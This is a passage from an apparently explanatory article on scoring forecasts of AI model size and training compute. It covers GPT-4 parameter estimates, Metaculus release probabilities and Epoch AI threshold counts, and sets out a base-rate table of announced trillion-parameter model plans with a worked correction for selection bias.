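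### Forecasts that someone can score

*GPT-4 Predictions* made the opposite error. It assumed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 A100 GPUs for one to six months, which gave a median estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then applied the Chinchilla results and predicted about 200 billion parameters. If the leaked figures are right, this was too low by a factor of nine.

The compute estimate was too low by a factor of three or four, but most of the error came from assuming a dense model. If one or two of GPT-4's eight parts processed each token, it had roughly 220 to 440 billion active parameters, so the forecast was close to the number of active parameters but far from the total.

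Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people on questions with fixed rules for deciding the answer. *GPT-4 Predictions* noted that forecasters on one such platform, Metaculus, gave a 50% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4 by May 2023 and about a 93% chance that it would by the end of the year. OpenAI released it in March 2023. The outcome was clear, but one result can't show whether such probabilities are reliable in general.

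A question about GPT-4's parameter count would still have no official answer because OpenAI has not published the number, and Nesov's forecasts about serving flagship models are hard to score for the same reason. A question about size needs to specify its source, whether it means total or active parameters, and how it will be resolved if the developer never publishes the number. Questions about training compute are slightly easier to resolve because outsiders can estimate compute from the chips used and the training time. But if an estimate is uncertain by a factor of two and falls near the question's threshold, it may be unclear whether the model crossed it.

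Another approach is to forecast how many models will pass a compute threshold. Epoch AI does this through 2030 using three inputs: investment in the largest run, the number of models per year, and how many of them come close to the largest in compute. It varies all three to get a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and says the number of all published models could easily be four times higher for thresholds well below the largest runs.

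### A base rate for announced models

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster needs a list of plans chosen by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. The table includes eight plans for models with at least a trillion parameters, all with reasonably good records of both the plan and what later happened to it.

| Plan | Year of plan | Promised date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
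| AuroraGPT, up to 1 trillion | 2023 | 2024 | Much smaller models |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, nearly 2 trillion | 2025 | – | Never released |
| BharatGen, up to 1 trillion | 2025 | – | 17 billion so far |
| Grok 5, 6 trillion | 2025 | Early 2026 | Not released |
| xAI model, 1.5 trillion | 2026 | Late May 2026 | Released in July as Grok 4.5 |
| xAI model, 10 trillion | 2026 | – | Not released |
| Grok 4.6, 2 trillion | 2026 | – | Released with 1.5 trillion |
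| Grok 4.8, 2.5 trillion | 2026 | – | In testing |

The success rate depends on the question:

- On time: none of the three plans with a promised date succeeded.
- At the stated size by now: one of the eight did, or two if xAI's two-trillion-parameter model became Grok 4.7.
- At the stated size ever: the answer could be anything from one to seven of the eight, because most of the plans are still open.

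None of the three plans was on time. A common correction adds one success and one failure to the count, which puts the chance of being on time at 1/5, or 20%. The data also fit much higher rates. If each plan had a 63% chance of being on time, all three would still be late about 5% of the time. Five of the eight plans come from xAI, so the table partly measures Musk's optimism.

The table makes the industry's record look worse than it is because companies are selective about what they announce. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba generally give a model's size when they launch it, so their successes never appear as plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose sizes. The table therefore consists mostly of plans from companies that like to announce large numbers early and from public projects that had to state a goal to get funding.

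A forecaster who counts released models instead has the opposite problem. Kimi K2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and LongCat-2.0 would give five successes out of five, because a run that fails in private leaves no release to count. If *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that become public and *b* the share of failures that do, the rate an outsider sees is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

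With a true rate of 60%, and with 90% of successes but only 30% of failures becoming public, the outsider sees 82%.

Plans also need time to succeed or fail, so a forecaster can set a fixed period, such as 18 months from the announcement, and count only plans at least that old. It would be unfair to count Grok 4.8 as a failure in December 2026, because Musk gave its size only in September. Leaving out every open plan would overstate how often plans finish on time, because late plans stay open longest. Only two plans in the table, AuroraGPT and Behemoth, are at least 18 months old, and both failed.

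A forecaster might reasonably give a newly announced model about a 20% chance of release on time and at the stated size, and a considerably higher chance of release at that size eventually. Evidence about the developer can then move these estimates. A lab that already has enough chips and a finished model half the size deserves better odds than a consortium that has trained a 17-billion-parameter model. But multiplying the base rate by the chance that enough chips will be available could count the same obstacle twice, because a lack of chips may have caused some of the past failures.
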